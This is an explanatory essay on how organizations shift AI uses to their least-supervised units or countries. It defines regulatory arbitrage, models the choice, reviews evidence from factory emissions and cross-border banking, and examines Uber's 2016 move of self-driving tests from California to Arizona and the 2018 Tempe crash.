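# Regulatory arbitrage inside organizations that deploy AI across units and countries

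## How an AI use can move to the least-supervised part of an organization

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging an activity so that lighter rules apply to it. It is best known in tax and finance, where a company may book its profits in a low-tax country or keep risky loans in a subsidiary largely exempt from banking rules. In internal regulatory arbitrage, managers place an activity in a particular part of their own organization because rules or supervision are weakest there.

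A company that wants to use AI to score job applicants, test a driverless car or try out a chatbot can often choose among several teams, subsidiaries, countries or cloud providers. Checks on AI are rarely equally strict across these venues. Regulators and courts impose some of them, while others come from within the company, such as from a legal department, a safety board or a team that tests models before anyone relies on them. By moving the work to another venue, the company can avoid either kind of check.

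### What counts, and what does not

Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, compares the main definitions of regulatory arbitrage. For the tax scholar Victor Fleischer, arbitrage exploits a gap between the economic substance of a deal and its regulatory treatment. His example is a company that would do best to incorporate in Delaware but chooses Bermuda to save tax, even though its business is the same either way. Annelise Riles separates jurisdictional arbitrage, which uses differences between places, from categorical arbitrage, which uses differences between legal labels for similar things. The internet radio company Pandora tried the categorical kind when it bought a terrestrial radio station to count as a mixed business and pay lower royalties. An organization can use both kinds with AI, by sending a project to a subsidiary abroad or by leaving it where it is and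 labeling it research.

Moving an AI use within an organization is regulatory arbitrage if the use is substantially the same in both venues, supervision of it differs between them, and that difference influenced the choice. For example, an insurer's claims team wants a model to flag suspicious claims. The group's legal reviewers are slow and may well refuse, so a sister company abroad runs the model and sends back the flags. The use has not changed, because the model, the customers and the consequences for a customer under suspicion are all the same. If the sister company had only tried the model on invented claims, that would have been a different use, with much less to supervise. Supervision depends as much on what reviewers do as on what the rules require, so a strict policy that nobody enforces counts as weak supervision.

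Motive is harder to establish. Weak supervision need not be the only reason for the choice, but it has to make a difference. A quick move after a refusal at home suggests that the claims team would not have gone abroad if both reviews had been equally strict. If the foreign office already had the data and the engineers, the team might have gone anyway. Motive should be inferred cautiously, because business reasons and other reasons are hard to separate, as UNCTAD's *Investor Nationality*, a chapter of the UN trade body's 2016 investment report, finds. The chapter traces much of the complexity of corporate groups to growth, mergers and historical accident.

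Facebook is a fairly clear example, though it involves data rather than AI. Shortly before the GDPR, the EU's strict privacy law, took effect, the company changed its terms so that its US headquarters would handle the data of 1.5 billion users instead of its Irish office. The service stayed the same, and the timing suggests that Facebook made the change because American privacy law was less strict. Pollman notes that Facebook had managed the data in Ireland in the first place to benefit from low corporate taxes.

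Regulatory arbitrage aims to stay lawful in the chosen venue, so running a system in a country whose law forbids it does not qualify. A court may still find later that the stricter rule applied all along. Legal scholars use the term "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues the forms of avoision that companies might use against the EU's AI Act.

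Adapting to local law is not arbitrage. A company that labels AI-generated images only in countries that require labels has not moved the work, though it would be moving it if it started serving a country that requires labels from one that does not. An employee who pastes company files into an unapproved chatbot is not engaging in arbitrage either, because the employee avoids review altogether. The insurer's claims team gets approval from a weaker reviewer, and its move is harder to spot because it can show the paperwork afterwards. The team is also forum shopping, which means choosing the reviewer, regulator or court most likely to give the wanted answer. Forum shopping does not always require a move, because sometimes two reviewers have authority over the same project in the same place.

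### How a group is built

A "bank" is often a collection of legally distinct entities with different regulatory and reporting duties, according to *Behind the ATM* (2026) on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. Most multinationals are built the same way, as Palan (2024) describes in *Voice, Exit… Arbitrage*. Investors set up a holding company, which sets up subsidiaries and owns most of their shares. As majority owner, it picks their boards, which pick their managers. Subsidiaries can also set up subsidiaries. All these companies are legally separate, but they act as one centrally coordinated body.

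Headquarters is the central management, including its legal, risk and safety functions. Business units, such as a cloud division or a retail bank, need not match the organization's legal structure. One unit may operate within a single subsidiary or across dozens.

The database behind the OECD's *Monitoring multinational enterprises* (2025) links the world's 500 largest multinationals to more than 130,000 subsidiaries, an average of about 260 each. In UNCTAD's 2015 sample of 100 leading multinationals, the average group had 549 affiliates in 56 countries, across seven levels of ownership. Such groups are rare. Nearly 70 percent of multinationals had exactly one foreign affiliate, so mainly the largest groups can choose among dozens of foreign subsidiaries.

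Managers do not always give orders through the ownership chain. UNCTAD points out that a manager at the top may directly instruct an affiliate several levels below, and that the head of an important plant may outrank the head of the financing company that formally owns it. If each company in the group reviews only its own AI projects, a project organized along management lines, with engineers in one company and data in another, may have no obvious reviewer.

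Palan argues more broadly that political scientists have studied how companies respond to an unwelcome rule by lobbying against it ("voice") or leaving the country ("exit"), but have neglected how companies can stay where they are and route the transaction through a subsidiary elsewhere. This third option costs less than leaving and causes less political trouble.

### Why supervision differs among the parts

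The most obvious reason supervision varies within an organization is that local laws differ. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) contrasts the EU's assessments before a system reaches the market, China's control of content in advance, South Korea's duties for "high-impact" systems and the shift toward deregulation in the United States. A group can also find lighter rules within one country. American capital requirements apply to the deposit-taking bank and to the group as a whole, but not to each nonbank subsidiary, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Capitalizing on Nonbanks* (2026). The parent directly controls about 90 percent of those subsidiaries, so the same management can choose among companies that face quite different rules.

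Even under a single law, some units get much less scrutiny than others. This happened at Wells Fargo, an American bank, in a scandal that did not involve AI. Employees of its retail arm, the Community Bank, opened accounts that customers had not authorized. The independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) identifies sales targets as the root cause. As the targets became harder to reach, the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012. The unit's leaders tolerated poor accounts because tighter quality rules might also have reduced good sales. A business unit with an AI product to launch and a quarterly target to meet has a similar reason to dislike careful review.

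Thin staffing and limited authority made things worse. PYMNTS quotes the inquiry's finding that the bank's central risk function was "still a work in progress" in 2013–2015, and that its chief had limited authority over the Community Bank. The unit's own risk officer worked with the unit's head to keep problems from going further up. The board learned only from the September 2016 settlements that the bank had fired some 5,300 employees over sales practices. The directors who wrote the inquiry's report had an interest in placing the fault below themselves, which is a reason to read their account of the board with some care. The episode was not arbitrage, since nobody had moved the sales to that unit to escape supervision, but it shows how little a headquarters may see of a unit in its own country.

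Physical distance seems to matter as well. Strategic Finance's *Corporate Misconduct and Manager Visits* reports on American facilities between 2000 and 2017. When new air routes cut the trip from headquarters by at least two hours each way, the average business recorded 23.4 percent fewer penalties, mostly for workplace safety and environmental violations. The study compared each facility with the same company's other sites and with other companies' sites nearby, so a general local improvement is an unlikely explanation. It tracked the easier journeys but not the visits themselves. Distance may matter less for AI, because headquarters can read a system's logs from another continent if the unit keeps and shares them.

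### Connecting factors

Which rule does a move leave behind? That depends on the connecting factor, the fact that makes a rule apply. Common ones include:

- Where a machine stands. A state's road rules cover a self-driving car on that state's roads, wherever its programmers work.
- Who owns a company. Almost 80 percent of countries prohibit majority foreign ownership in at least one industry, by UNCTAD's count.
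- Which company in the group handles the activity. Facebook's change of terms worked on this factor.
- Where the user sits. Google, facing claims under an Illinois law on biometric data, argued that the conduct had taken place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, as Yew and colleagues recount, and stressed that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.
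- Where someone uses the output. The EU's AI Act can reach a foreign system on this ground.

Some of these facts are much easier to change than others. An engineer can switch a server's location in a settings menu, and a lawyer can rewrite a contract to name another subsidiary, but an organization can't relocate the people its system affects, such as the residents of Illinois. A rule that depends on where those people live is therefore harder to avoid than one that depends on where the hardware is.

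Internal policies also have connecting factors, the facts that determine whether a rule applies. For example, if a safety board reviews "products released to customers", a team can avoid review by calling the release a pilot.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a business unit can propose the same use in either of two venues. Its expected payoff in a venue is

(1 − q)v − c − m

where v is the value of the use to the unit, q the chance that the reviewer refuses it, c the cost of the review and m the cost of moving there. The unit pays c and m whatever the answer, and a refused use is worth nothing. The figures below are illustrative, with v = 100. They could describe the insurer's claims model.

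| | Home | Away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of refusal (q) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Cost of review (c) | 10 | 2 |
| Cost of moving (m) | 0 | 15 |
| Unit's expected payoff | 60 | 78 |
| Expected harm borne by the group | 10 | 40 |
| Payoff less harm | 50 | 38 |

The unit gains 18 by moving while the group loses 12, because the unit collects the value and the whole group pays for the fines, lawsuits and repairs.

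Moving saves the unit 25 in avoided refusals (0.25 × 100) and 8 in review costs, so the unit is worse off moving once the cost of the move, m, exceeds 33. This restates a condition that Pollman takes from Fleischer, that such planning is rational while the regulatory savings outweigh the added transaction costs. The unit is also worse off moving if the home review applies in both venues. It would then face a 30 percent chance of refusal and a review cost of 10 in either venue, so it would get 60 by staying and, after the cost of moving, 45 by leaving.

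A faster review at home would not be enough to keep the use there. Cutting the review's cost from 10 to 2 raises the home payoff to 68, still short of 78, because most of the unit's gain from moving comes from the lower chance of a refusal. Charging the unit for harm works better, but the unit would have to bear more than 60 percent of the expected harm before staying became the better choice. With the other figures unchanged, a use worth less than 28 is not worth moving, so the uses that move will tend to be the valuable ones.

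The unit does better still by asking at home first and going abroad only after a refusal. That yields 60 + 0.3 × 78 = 83.4, as long as the reviewer abroad does not know or care about the first answer. Moving costs also deter the unit less under this strategy, because once refused it gains nothing by staying and would accept a moving cost of up to 93. A rule that a refusal applies to the use at every venue removes this option.

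The model leaves out harm to outsiders that never becomes a cost to the group. If the group's expected harm away were 20 instead of 40, the group would also come out ahead, by 8, and headquarters would have no financial reason to stop the move, however badly it turned out for the public. Only an outside rule, or a headquarters that cares about more than money, could then stop it.

### The opposite expectation: the strictest rule everywhere

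Large groups could plausibly do the reverse and apply their strictest rule in every venue, because running several versions of a product or process can cost more than complying with that rule everywhere. This is called the "Brussels effect", after the seat of the EU's institutions. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. By this reasoning, the insurer would use one review for the whole group because that is cheaper than running several.

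The three scholars doubt that the Brussels effect will hold for AI, at least in the short to medium term. Under that effect, companies would build to the European standard and sell the same product everywhere, but Meta and Apple have delayed or skipped European launches of their latest models, citing legal uncertainty. This is hardly evidence for arbitrage, because the companies held products back from a market rather than moving work to a less restricted place. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, an opinion piece from United Nations University, predicts that developers will make such moves, but it offers no data.

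Pollman asks why companies do not engage in more arbitrage, given how many legal differences they could exploit. Part of her answer is that laws come in bundles, so a country with a convenient rule may lack the engineers, investors or other laws that a company wants. Public anger can also make an aggressive strategy expensive. In the model these are moving costs, which may well exceed the savings for a whole business but are probably small for one AI project inside a group that already has an office in the lax country.

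Researchers could test the two expectations when a country tightens its rules on some AI use. If the Brussels effect holds, the group's units elsewhere change their practice as well, and refusal rates for similar proposals converge. If arbitrage is occurring, the use shrinks in the strict country and soon afterwards grows in a laxer part of the same group, with the same model and often the same staff. Growth abroad is weak evidence by itself because AI use is growing almost everywhere, so researchers would want to compare the group with others that face the same tightening but have no laxer affiliate.

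Banking research has found signs of arbitrage. Frame, Mihov and Sanz (2017) found that American bank groups were more likely to have subsidiaries in countries with weaker supervision, and Cetorelli and Kundu found that groups met a stricter rule on their banks by shifting capital out of their nonbanks. A single company may standardize some products worldwide and still move other work to where review is easier. A phone maker saves money by building one charger for every country, but a chatbot experiment needs no production line, so running it in the country with the easier reviewer may cost nothing extra. Banks file detailed reports on each subsidiary, whereas hardly any company publishes where it ran a particular AI system. For AI, the best evidence would usually be the group's own approval records, showing the date, venue and decision each time a unit proposed the same use.

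## What studies of factories and banks show about shifting inside firms

Few companies publish approval records of that kind, and researchers have no agreed unit for counting AI use the way they count loans or tons of carbon dioxide. The best causal evidence that companies move regulated activity among their own units therefore comes from outside AI. Each large American factory reports its greenhouse gas emissions to the government every year, along with its address and owner. Many multinationals tell investors how much they emit in each country, and surveys in central and eastern Europe have asked thousands of businesses whether they could get a bank loan.

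### Telling a move from a decline

Suppose California adopts a strict new rule, and a company's factory there then cuts production by a fifth. The company may have moved the work to another state, but it may also have lost customers, or its whole industry may have slumped. To find out, a researcher can check how production changed over the same period at the company's other factories and at those of a competitor with no factory in California. The figures below are invented.

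| Factory | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, California | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Company A, Texas | 100 | 112 | +12 |
| Company B, Texas | 100 | 102 | +2 |

Output at Company A's Texas factory grew by 10 units more than at Company B's, so A seems to have moved about 10 units of output there. It either stopped making the rest or lost those sales to someone else. An industry slump would have hurt all three factories, and trouble at Company A would have hurt both of A's factories.

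Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison because it compares one change with another. It assumes that the factories would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the factories changed by similar amounts before the rule took effect. B may also have picked up some of A's lost customers, in which case A moved more than 10.

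The gap between A's own two factories is 32, which is more than the California factory lost, because it adds the Texas gain to the California loss. Some published estimates are gaps of this kind, so they overstate the fall in the regulated place whenever part of the activity has moved.

### California's carbon price and plants in other states

Since 2013, California has required large emitters to hold a permit for every ton of greenhouse gas. The state gives away some permits, and companies buy the rest at auction or from one another. In most other states, industrial plants needed no permit, although a ton emitted there does the same damage to the climate. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, asked whether companies responded by shifting emissions among their own plants. They followed 2,806 industrial plants owned by 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. Only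 70 of the companies owned plants both in California and elsewhere.

In simplified form, their main regression is

log(1 + emissions) = β × (California plant × 2013 or later) + plant effect + industry-year effect + company controls + error

The plant effect removes lasting differences between plants, and the industry-year effect removes industry-wide booms and slumps. β then measures the extra change at California plants once the rule applied. A second regression covers only plants outside California and compares those whose owners also have California plants with those whose owners have none.

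Across all 70 companies, emissions from California plants fell 15 percent relative to the companies' plants in other states. Bartram and colleagues separated companies that could easily raise outside money from those that could not, which they call financially constrained. They sorted the companies by six standard measures, such as size and credit rating, using data from 2003 to 2008 so that the rule could not have affected the sorting. Among constrained companies, California emissions fell 33 percent relative to plants in other states. Those companies' plants outside California raised emissions 29 percent more than the plants of constrained companies with no presence in the state. Neither effect was measurable among unconstrained companies.

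The estimates shrink to 28 and 18 percent when the regression controls for industry trends and company characteristics, and the 18 percent estimate is only weakly significant. These percentages are approximate, since a coefficient of −0.28 on a logged outcome means a fall of about 24 percent.

Emissions per dollar of sales did not change in either place, while sales fell in California and rose elsewhere, which suggests that the companies moved production rather than making their California plants cleaner. The growth came mainly at plants that did the same job as the California ones, and it was concentrated in nearby states and in states with lighter environmental rules. One oil company had campaigned against the program with placards at its California gas pumps. Over the next three years, it cut emissions at one of its largest California refineries by 8 percent and raised them by more than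 10 percent at some of its largest refineries in states such as Louisiana and Texas.

Better business prospects elsewhere probably don't explain the shift, because California's economy grew faster than most in those years, at 4.1 percent a year. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if Texas or Louisiana had adopted the rule, they found no similar pattern. Constrained companies with plants both inside and outside California emitted about 21 percent more in total, so the rule seems to have backfired for them.

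The main weakness is that the finding rests on perhaps 35 constrained companies, about half of the 70 studied. When the analysis controls for everything that affected a whole company in a given year, its strictest test, the difference between constrained and unconstrained companies in California shrinks by about a third, from −0.39 to −0.27. A similar check cuts the estimate for plants elsewhere by almost half. The sales figures are less reliable than the emissions figures because the researchers had to divide some company totals among plants by formula.

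Bartram and colleagues left power plants out of their main sample, but another study covers them. *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the electricity sector* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Hohl, 2019) compared monthly operations at plants across the western grid from 2009 to 2016, and its results also suggest that emissions moved out of the state. This makes the California shift more credible, but it is weaker evidence about shifting inside firms, because electricity can move between companies as easily as within one.

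### Why the companies short of money moved

The difference between the two groups gives some evidence of motive. A company that can borrow cheaply keeps running every plant that makes a profit. The permits reduced profits at California plants but didn't eliminate them, so such a company had no reason to cut back there. A company short of money has to rank its plants and fund only the best. For the average constrained company with high-emitting California plants, the permits cost about $20 million a year, equal to roughly 9 percent of its tax bill, which was apparently enough to move those plants down the ranking.

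So the companies that moved were the ones for which the cost of the rule mattered most, as one would expect if the rule was the reason. They may not have particularly wanted to escape supervision, since a manager with a fixed budget could have made the same choice after a rise in California rents.

But constrained companies also had more idle capacity, and they shifted emissions almost entirely to plants with plenty of it. They may have done so partly because they had room to, while richer companies were already running their plants near full capacity. The study cannot fully separate the effect of needing to shift emissions from the effect of being able to, and this distinction matters a good deal for AI.

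### Multinationals and their home countries

The California evidence covers only one rule in one state. In *Exporting Pollution*, Ben-David, Jang and colleagues (2020) studied the same question worldwide, using emissions that 1,970 large listed companies, based in 48 countries, reported for each country between 2008 and 2015. They measured the strictness of each country's environmental policy by multiplying two scores from a World Economic Forum survey of business leaders, one for how strict the rules are and one for how well the government enforces them.

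Companies from stricter countries emitted less at home and more abroad. When home strictness was one standard deviation higher, direct emissions at home were up to 29 percent lower, emissions abroad were up to 43 percent higher, and worldwide emissions were about 14 percent lower. These percentages come from separate regressions, so they do not add up in tons. For the average company, the first two would mean about 0.54 million tons less at home and 0.56 million tons more abroad, which almost cancel out. The estimated global reduction is therefore less certain than the shift abroad. It is also smaller when suppliers' emissions are included, though only about 40 percent of the companies reported those.

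Most of this evidence compares countries, and strict countries differ from lax ones in many other ways. Policy scores changed little within any country over eight years, and when Ben-David and colleagues looked only at changes within countries, the link with foreign emissions became weak. The companies also reported their own figures, although the results held among companies whose figures an outside auditor had checked.

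The study's most useful test for understanding internal arbitrage is whether strict rules at home pushed companies out or lax rules abroad drew them in. To test for a push, the researchers compared companies from different home countries operating in the same foreign country in the same year. Those whose home countries had tightened their rules emitted more there. To test for a pull, they compared destinations for companies from the same home country and found that changes in a destination's rules had no detectable effect. The scores changed so little that the test could easily have missed a modest pull. Still, the result is more consistent with companies leaving a strict place for one they already know than with companies searching the world for the weakest supervisor.

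### Banks with strict regulators at home

A manufacturer escapes a domestic rule when it moves the regulated production abroad. Banks are more complicated, since a home regulator may restrict the parent while a different regulator supervises the foreign subsidiary. Ongena, Popov and Udell asked whether strict rules at home lead banks to lend more carelessly in other countries in *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play* (2013). Their data cover 155 banks and more than 9,600 businesses in 16 countries of central and eastern Europe, where western banks own much of the banking sector.

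The researchers compared towns within the same country. In the Czech Republic, for instance, subsidiaries of an Austrian, a Belgian and a French bank dominate the market. All three lend under Czech law, so if lending is riskier in the Austrian bank's towns than in the Belgian bank's, Czech regulation cannot be the cause. Surveys from 2005 and 2008 recorded which businesses wanted credit and failed to get it, including those too discouraged to apply. The researchers treated a business as riskier if its accounts had no outside audit, which was true of about half the businesses.

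Some home countries restrict banks' sideline activities, such as trading securities or selling insurance. In a 2011 draft of the study, an unaudited business's chance of being refused a loan was 6.9 percent lower in a town whose banks faced fairly tight restrictions at home than in one whose banks faced fairly loose ones. For audited businesses, the chance was the same in both towns. Banks under tighter restrictions at home were apparently more willing to take on the customers they knew least about.

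The pattern differed for other kinds of regulation. Rules that protected banks from competition at home were associated with more careful lending abroad. Stricter capital rules were associated with riskier lending mainly where home supervisors were weak, but that result was fragile. It was statistically significant under only one of three ways of matching banks to towns, and the estimate there was very large, a 58.6 percent lower chance that a bank would refuse a loan.

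Ongena and colleagues tentatively suggest that banks look for risk abroad when home rules cut into their profits. Rules that protect banks from competition raise profits, so they would have the opposite effect. This resembles the California finding, where the companies under the most financial pressure moved. It also means that "strict" is too crude a label, because two strict rules can push a bank in opposite directions.

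The evidence of shifting is weaker here than in California. The researchers did not know which bank had refused which business, so they assumed that businesses dealt with the banks in their own town. They also did not observe the same banks' lending at home, and a bank that lends freely abroad has not necessarily cut back elsewhere. A missing audit is only a rough sign of risk, and the study did not track whether borrowers repaid their loans. Banks also choose which countries and towns to enter. The researchers tried to correct for this using factors such as distance from headquarters. The results for activity restrictions and capital rules held, but the result for competition became much weaker.

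### Companies that do not shift

There is also good evidence that shifting is limited, some of it from the same studies. Half of the companies that could have moved emissions out of California did not measurably do so, and these were generally the larger ones. The constrained companies did not close their California plants or buy more plants elsewhere, though they were more likely to sell some in California. They mostly used the plants they already had. This is very different from the popular idea of a pollution haven, in which industry leaves and rebuilds wherever the rules are weakest.

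Some companies instead hold every site to one strict standard. Ben-David and colleagues report that Dowell, Hart and Yeung (2000) found a higher Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets, among companies that followed strict global environmental standards than among those that met only local ones. This suggests that arbitrage does not always pay, but it does not prove that the stricter standard made the companies more valuable. Prosperous companies can more easily afford a single high standard, as the California results would lead one to expect.

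Governance also seems to matter. In the multinational data, companies that scored above the median for corporate governance cut emissions at home when policy there was strict, and did not emit more abroad. Ben-David and colleagues had considered the opposite prediction, that well-run companies would shift more because shifting saves shareholders money. They suggest that such companies may plan for the longer term or attract investors who care about pollution. The score covers factors such as board structure and executive pay, so it gives little evidence of which control held emissions down.

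A unit can also lower its standards without moving anything. Akey and Appel (2021), whom Bartram and colleagues discuss, found that subsidiaries released more toxic pollution when the law shielded their parents from cleanup costs. The increase came mainly from lower investment in cleaner equipment. There was little sign of production moving between plants, so a study that looked only for relocation would have missed the increase.

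Ichiue and Lambert (2016) found in *Post-crisis International Banking* that tighter regulation explains about half of the fall in foreign lending relative to GDP between 2007 and 2013. This contradicts the idea that strict rules simply send loans abroad. It is compatible with the eastern European results, however, because a bank can lend less abroad overall and still be less selective about its borrowers there. Capital rules that count a whole group's loans would also apply wherever the group lends, so moving a loan to a subsidiary would not reduce the capital the group needs.

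### From factories to software

The constrained companies in California shifted work to plants with idle machines, and a company without idle machines would have had to build new capacity. A team that wants to run a model in another country can usually rent computers by the hour or use a sister company's existing system. Unless data, licenses or staff keep the project in place, a small difference in supervision might be enough to justify moving it, though no factory manager would consider moving production for so small a difference.

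The finding that rich companies did not shift production may not carry over either. A manufacturer with enough capital did not have to choose between California and Texas, because it could run both plants at a profit. The insurer in the earlier example needs each claim flagged only once, so it must choose where to do that however much money it has, and stricter review in one place is a reason to choose another. Shortages inside a company may still matter, but the company is more likely to be short of time before a launch than short of capital.

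A carbon price makes an activity more expensive but leaves the decision to the company, whereas a review board can refuse a project. In the payoff model, most of the gain from moving came from avoiding a refusal, and none of these studies measures how companies respond to that risk. The response could well be stronger than the response to a carbon price, because a refused project earns nothing at home.

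The bigger problem for researchers is detecting the move at all. A factory is in one place, but an AI system may have its engineers in one country, its servers in a second and the people it affects in a third, and a company can truthfully name any of them as the location. The comparison of Company A's factories also relies on production falling in one place when it rises in another. Because software can be copied, a company can keep a cautious version of its model running at home and start a less restricted one abroad, so that home use never falls. Researchers would then see only the growth abroad, unless the company let them match the two versions through its own logs.

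## Uber moves its self-driving tests from California to Arizona

In December 2016, the ride-hailing company Uber trucked its self-driving test cars from San Francisco to Arizona, one day after California's regulator forced it to end a trial in the city. Fifteen months later, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Cars are easier to track than software, and this case is unusually well documented because officials in both states explained their positions in public and federal investigators later examined how Uber supervised its tests.

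### Eight days in December 2016

Uber opened its San Francisco trial to the public on December 14, using Volvo SUVs with a person in the driver's seat. The company had no state permit to test autonomous vehicles, and that same day the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered it to stop. The DMV's chief counsel wrote that the launch would have been legal with a permit, according to Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*.

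Uber replied that it didn't need a permit. Its cars could not drive for long without a person watching over them, so Uber argued that they were not legally autonomous, although it advertised them as self-driving. This was an attempt at categorical arbitrage by relabeling the cars. The cars were still on the road two days after the order, as Reuters reported in Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016).

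On December 21 the DMV revoked the cars' registrations and Uber stopped the tests. The company said it was "now looking at where we can redeploy these cars" but remained committed to California (Fortune, 2016). The cars left for Arizona the next morning, according to *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State* (Kokalitcheva, 2016).

Arizona officials promoted the state's lighter rules. According to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), the state was ideal for such tests partly because "there are no special permits or licensing required". Governor Doug Ducey contrasted Arizona with California's "more bureaucracy and more regulation", as quoted in WGBH's *Arizona Governor Helped Make State Wild West for Driverless Cars* (2018).

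### What each state required

Much of what follows comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. Its investigators compared California's and Arizona's rules for testing self-driving cars with a person in the car.

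| | California | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to test | Permit from the DMV | Ordinary vehicle registration |
| Operator | Specially trained, and either driving or actively monitoring | Someone able to direct the car if necessary |
| Before using public roads | Testing in controlled conditions | No requirement |
| Crash reports | Special reports on test cars | Same duties as any driver |
| Reports of human takeovers | Yearly | None |
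| Power to stop tests | DMV could withhold a permit or revoke registrations | No permit to withhold, but the governor had Uber's tests suspended in 2018 |

The NTSB described California's conditions as they stood in 2019, but the state already required a permit, insurance and extensive data reporting in 2016, according to JD Supra's *California DMV Demands Halt to Uber*.

California's first testing regulations, from 2014, dealt with cars that had an operator on board, and the state added rules for driverless tests only in April 2018. Uber's argument that its cars needed no permit because a person was supervising them therefore looks weak, since the original permit was designed for supervised cars.

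In Arizona, however, an executive order of March 1, 2018 required companies to submit a written statement about their cars' safety and legal compliance only if they tested with nobody inside. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it never submitted a statement or an application.

### The crash in Tempe

Shortly before 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car was approaching at about 44 mph, driven by its software, with one operator in the driver's seat. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software kept changing how it classified her.

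| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
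| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been, which it could have used to work out that something was steadily crossing the road. It then treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object. When it briefly kept the label of vehicle or bicycle, it assumed the object would follow its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not included jaywalking among the goals it could assign to pedestrians.

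The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the pause began, and the car covered roughly 60 of the remaining 73 feet during that second. Even then it did not brake hard, because Uber had limited emergency braking to cases in which it could prevent a collision. The car sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown, then hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

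The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British research center, restaged the crash with a dummy on a closed course, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

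That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But people are very poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and this operator had completed the same route 73 times under the software's control.

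Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

Uber also had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the video. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and fired nine of them. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in the field.

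### What the safety board concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It said Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against inattention contributed to the crash, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's "insufficient oversight". Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

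The criticism of Arizona was partly about its response to the crash. Before the crash, the state had no process for reviewing the safety of tests. It still had none 20 months later, so another company could legally have tested exactly as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require each developer to submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and that the state have experts review the plan before granting a permit.

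### Was it arbitrage?

Uber ran much the same trial in both states, but Arizona supervised it far less. The timing is good evidence that the lighter supervision influenced the move. Arizona's weather and roads were just as attractive on December 13, yet Uber chose to launch in San Francisco. It moved to Arizona only after California enforced its rule over the following week.

Arizona had other attractions. Uber had announced a partnership with the University of Arizona in 2015, and the Arizona Department of Transportation (2025) lists climate, infrastructure and proving grounds among the state's advantages, along with its regulatory environment. These may explain why Uber picked Arizona over another lenient state. Pennsylvania, for example, had no testing guidance, and Uber's self-driving unit was based in Pittsburgh and already testing there. The evidence that California's rule pushed Uber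 out is therefore stronger than the evidence that Arizona's lack of rules drew it in, much as Ben-David and colleagues found for polluting multinationals.

What Uber was trying to avoid is less clear. California had not refused to let it test. The DMV's director offered to help speed up an application, which could have taken as little as three days, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*. Uber complained that permit holders had to report crashes and human takeovers, and that these reports became public.

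In the payoff model, then, Uber's move lowered the cost of review, c, but hardly lowered the chance of refusal, q. Trucking a fleet to another state seems a lot of trouble to avoid some reports. Uber may have badly wanted to keep its takeover figures private, or not wanted to concede that the law applied to its cars, though both explanations are conjecture. By the time of the crash, Uber was again testing in San Francisco, which required a permit, so its objection evidently did not last.

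That return to California also makes it harder to blame the move for Herzberg's death. All of Uber's 2017 Volvos used the same driving system, so California's permit process had apparently allowed the software that failed in Tempe onto the state's roads. The California permit required one trained operator rather than two. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and included motorized dummies that imitated jaywalkers, so it might well have satisfied a reviewer.

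Public takeover reports might have exposed the software's trouble with pedestrians earlier, but nobody has shown that they would have. Such reports can also make testing more dangerous. Koopman and Osyk, whose research the NTSB cites, warn that a developer might lower its takeover count by letting the software stay in control for longer in risky situations.

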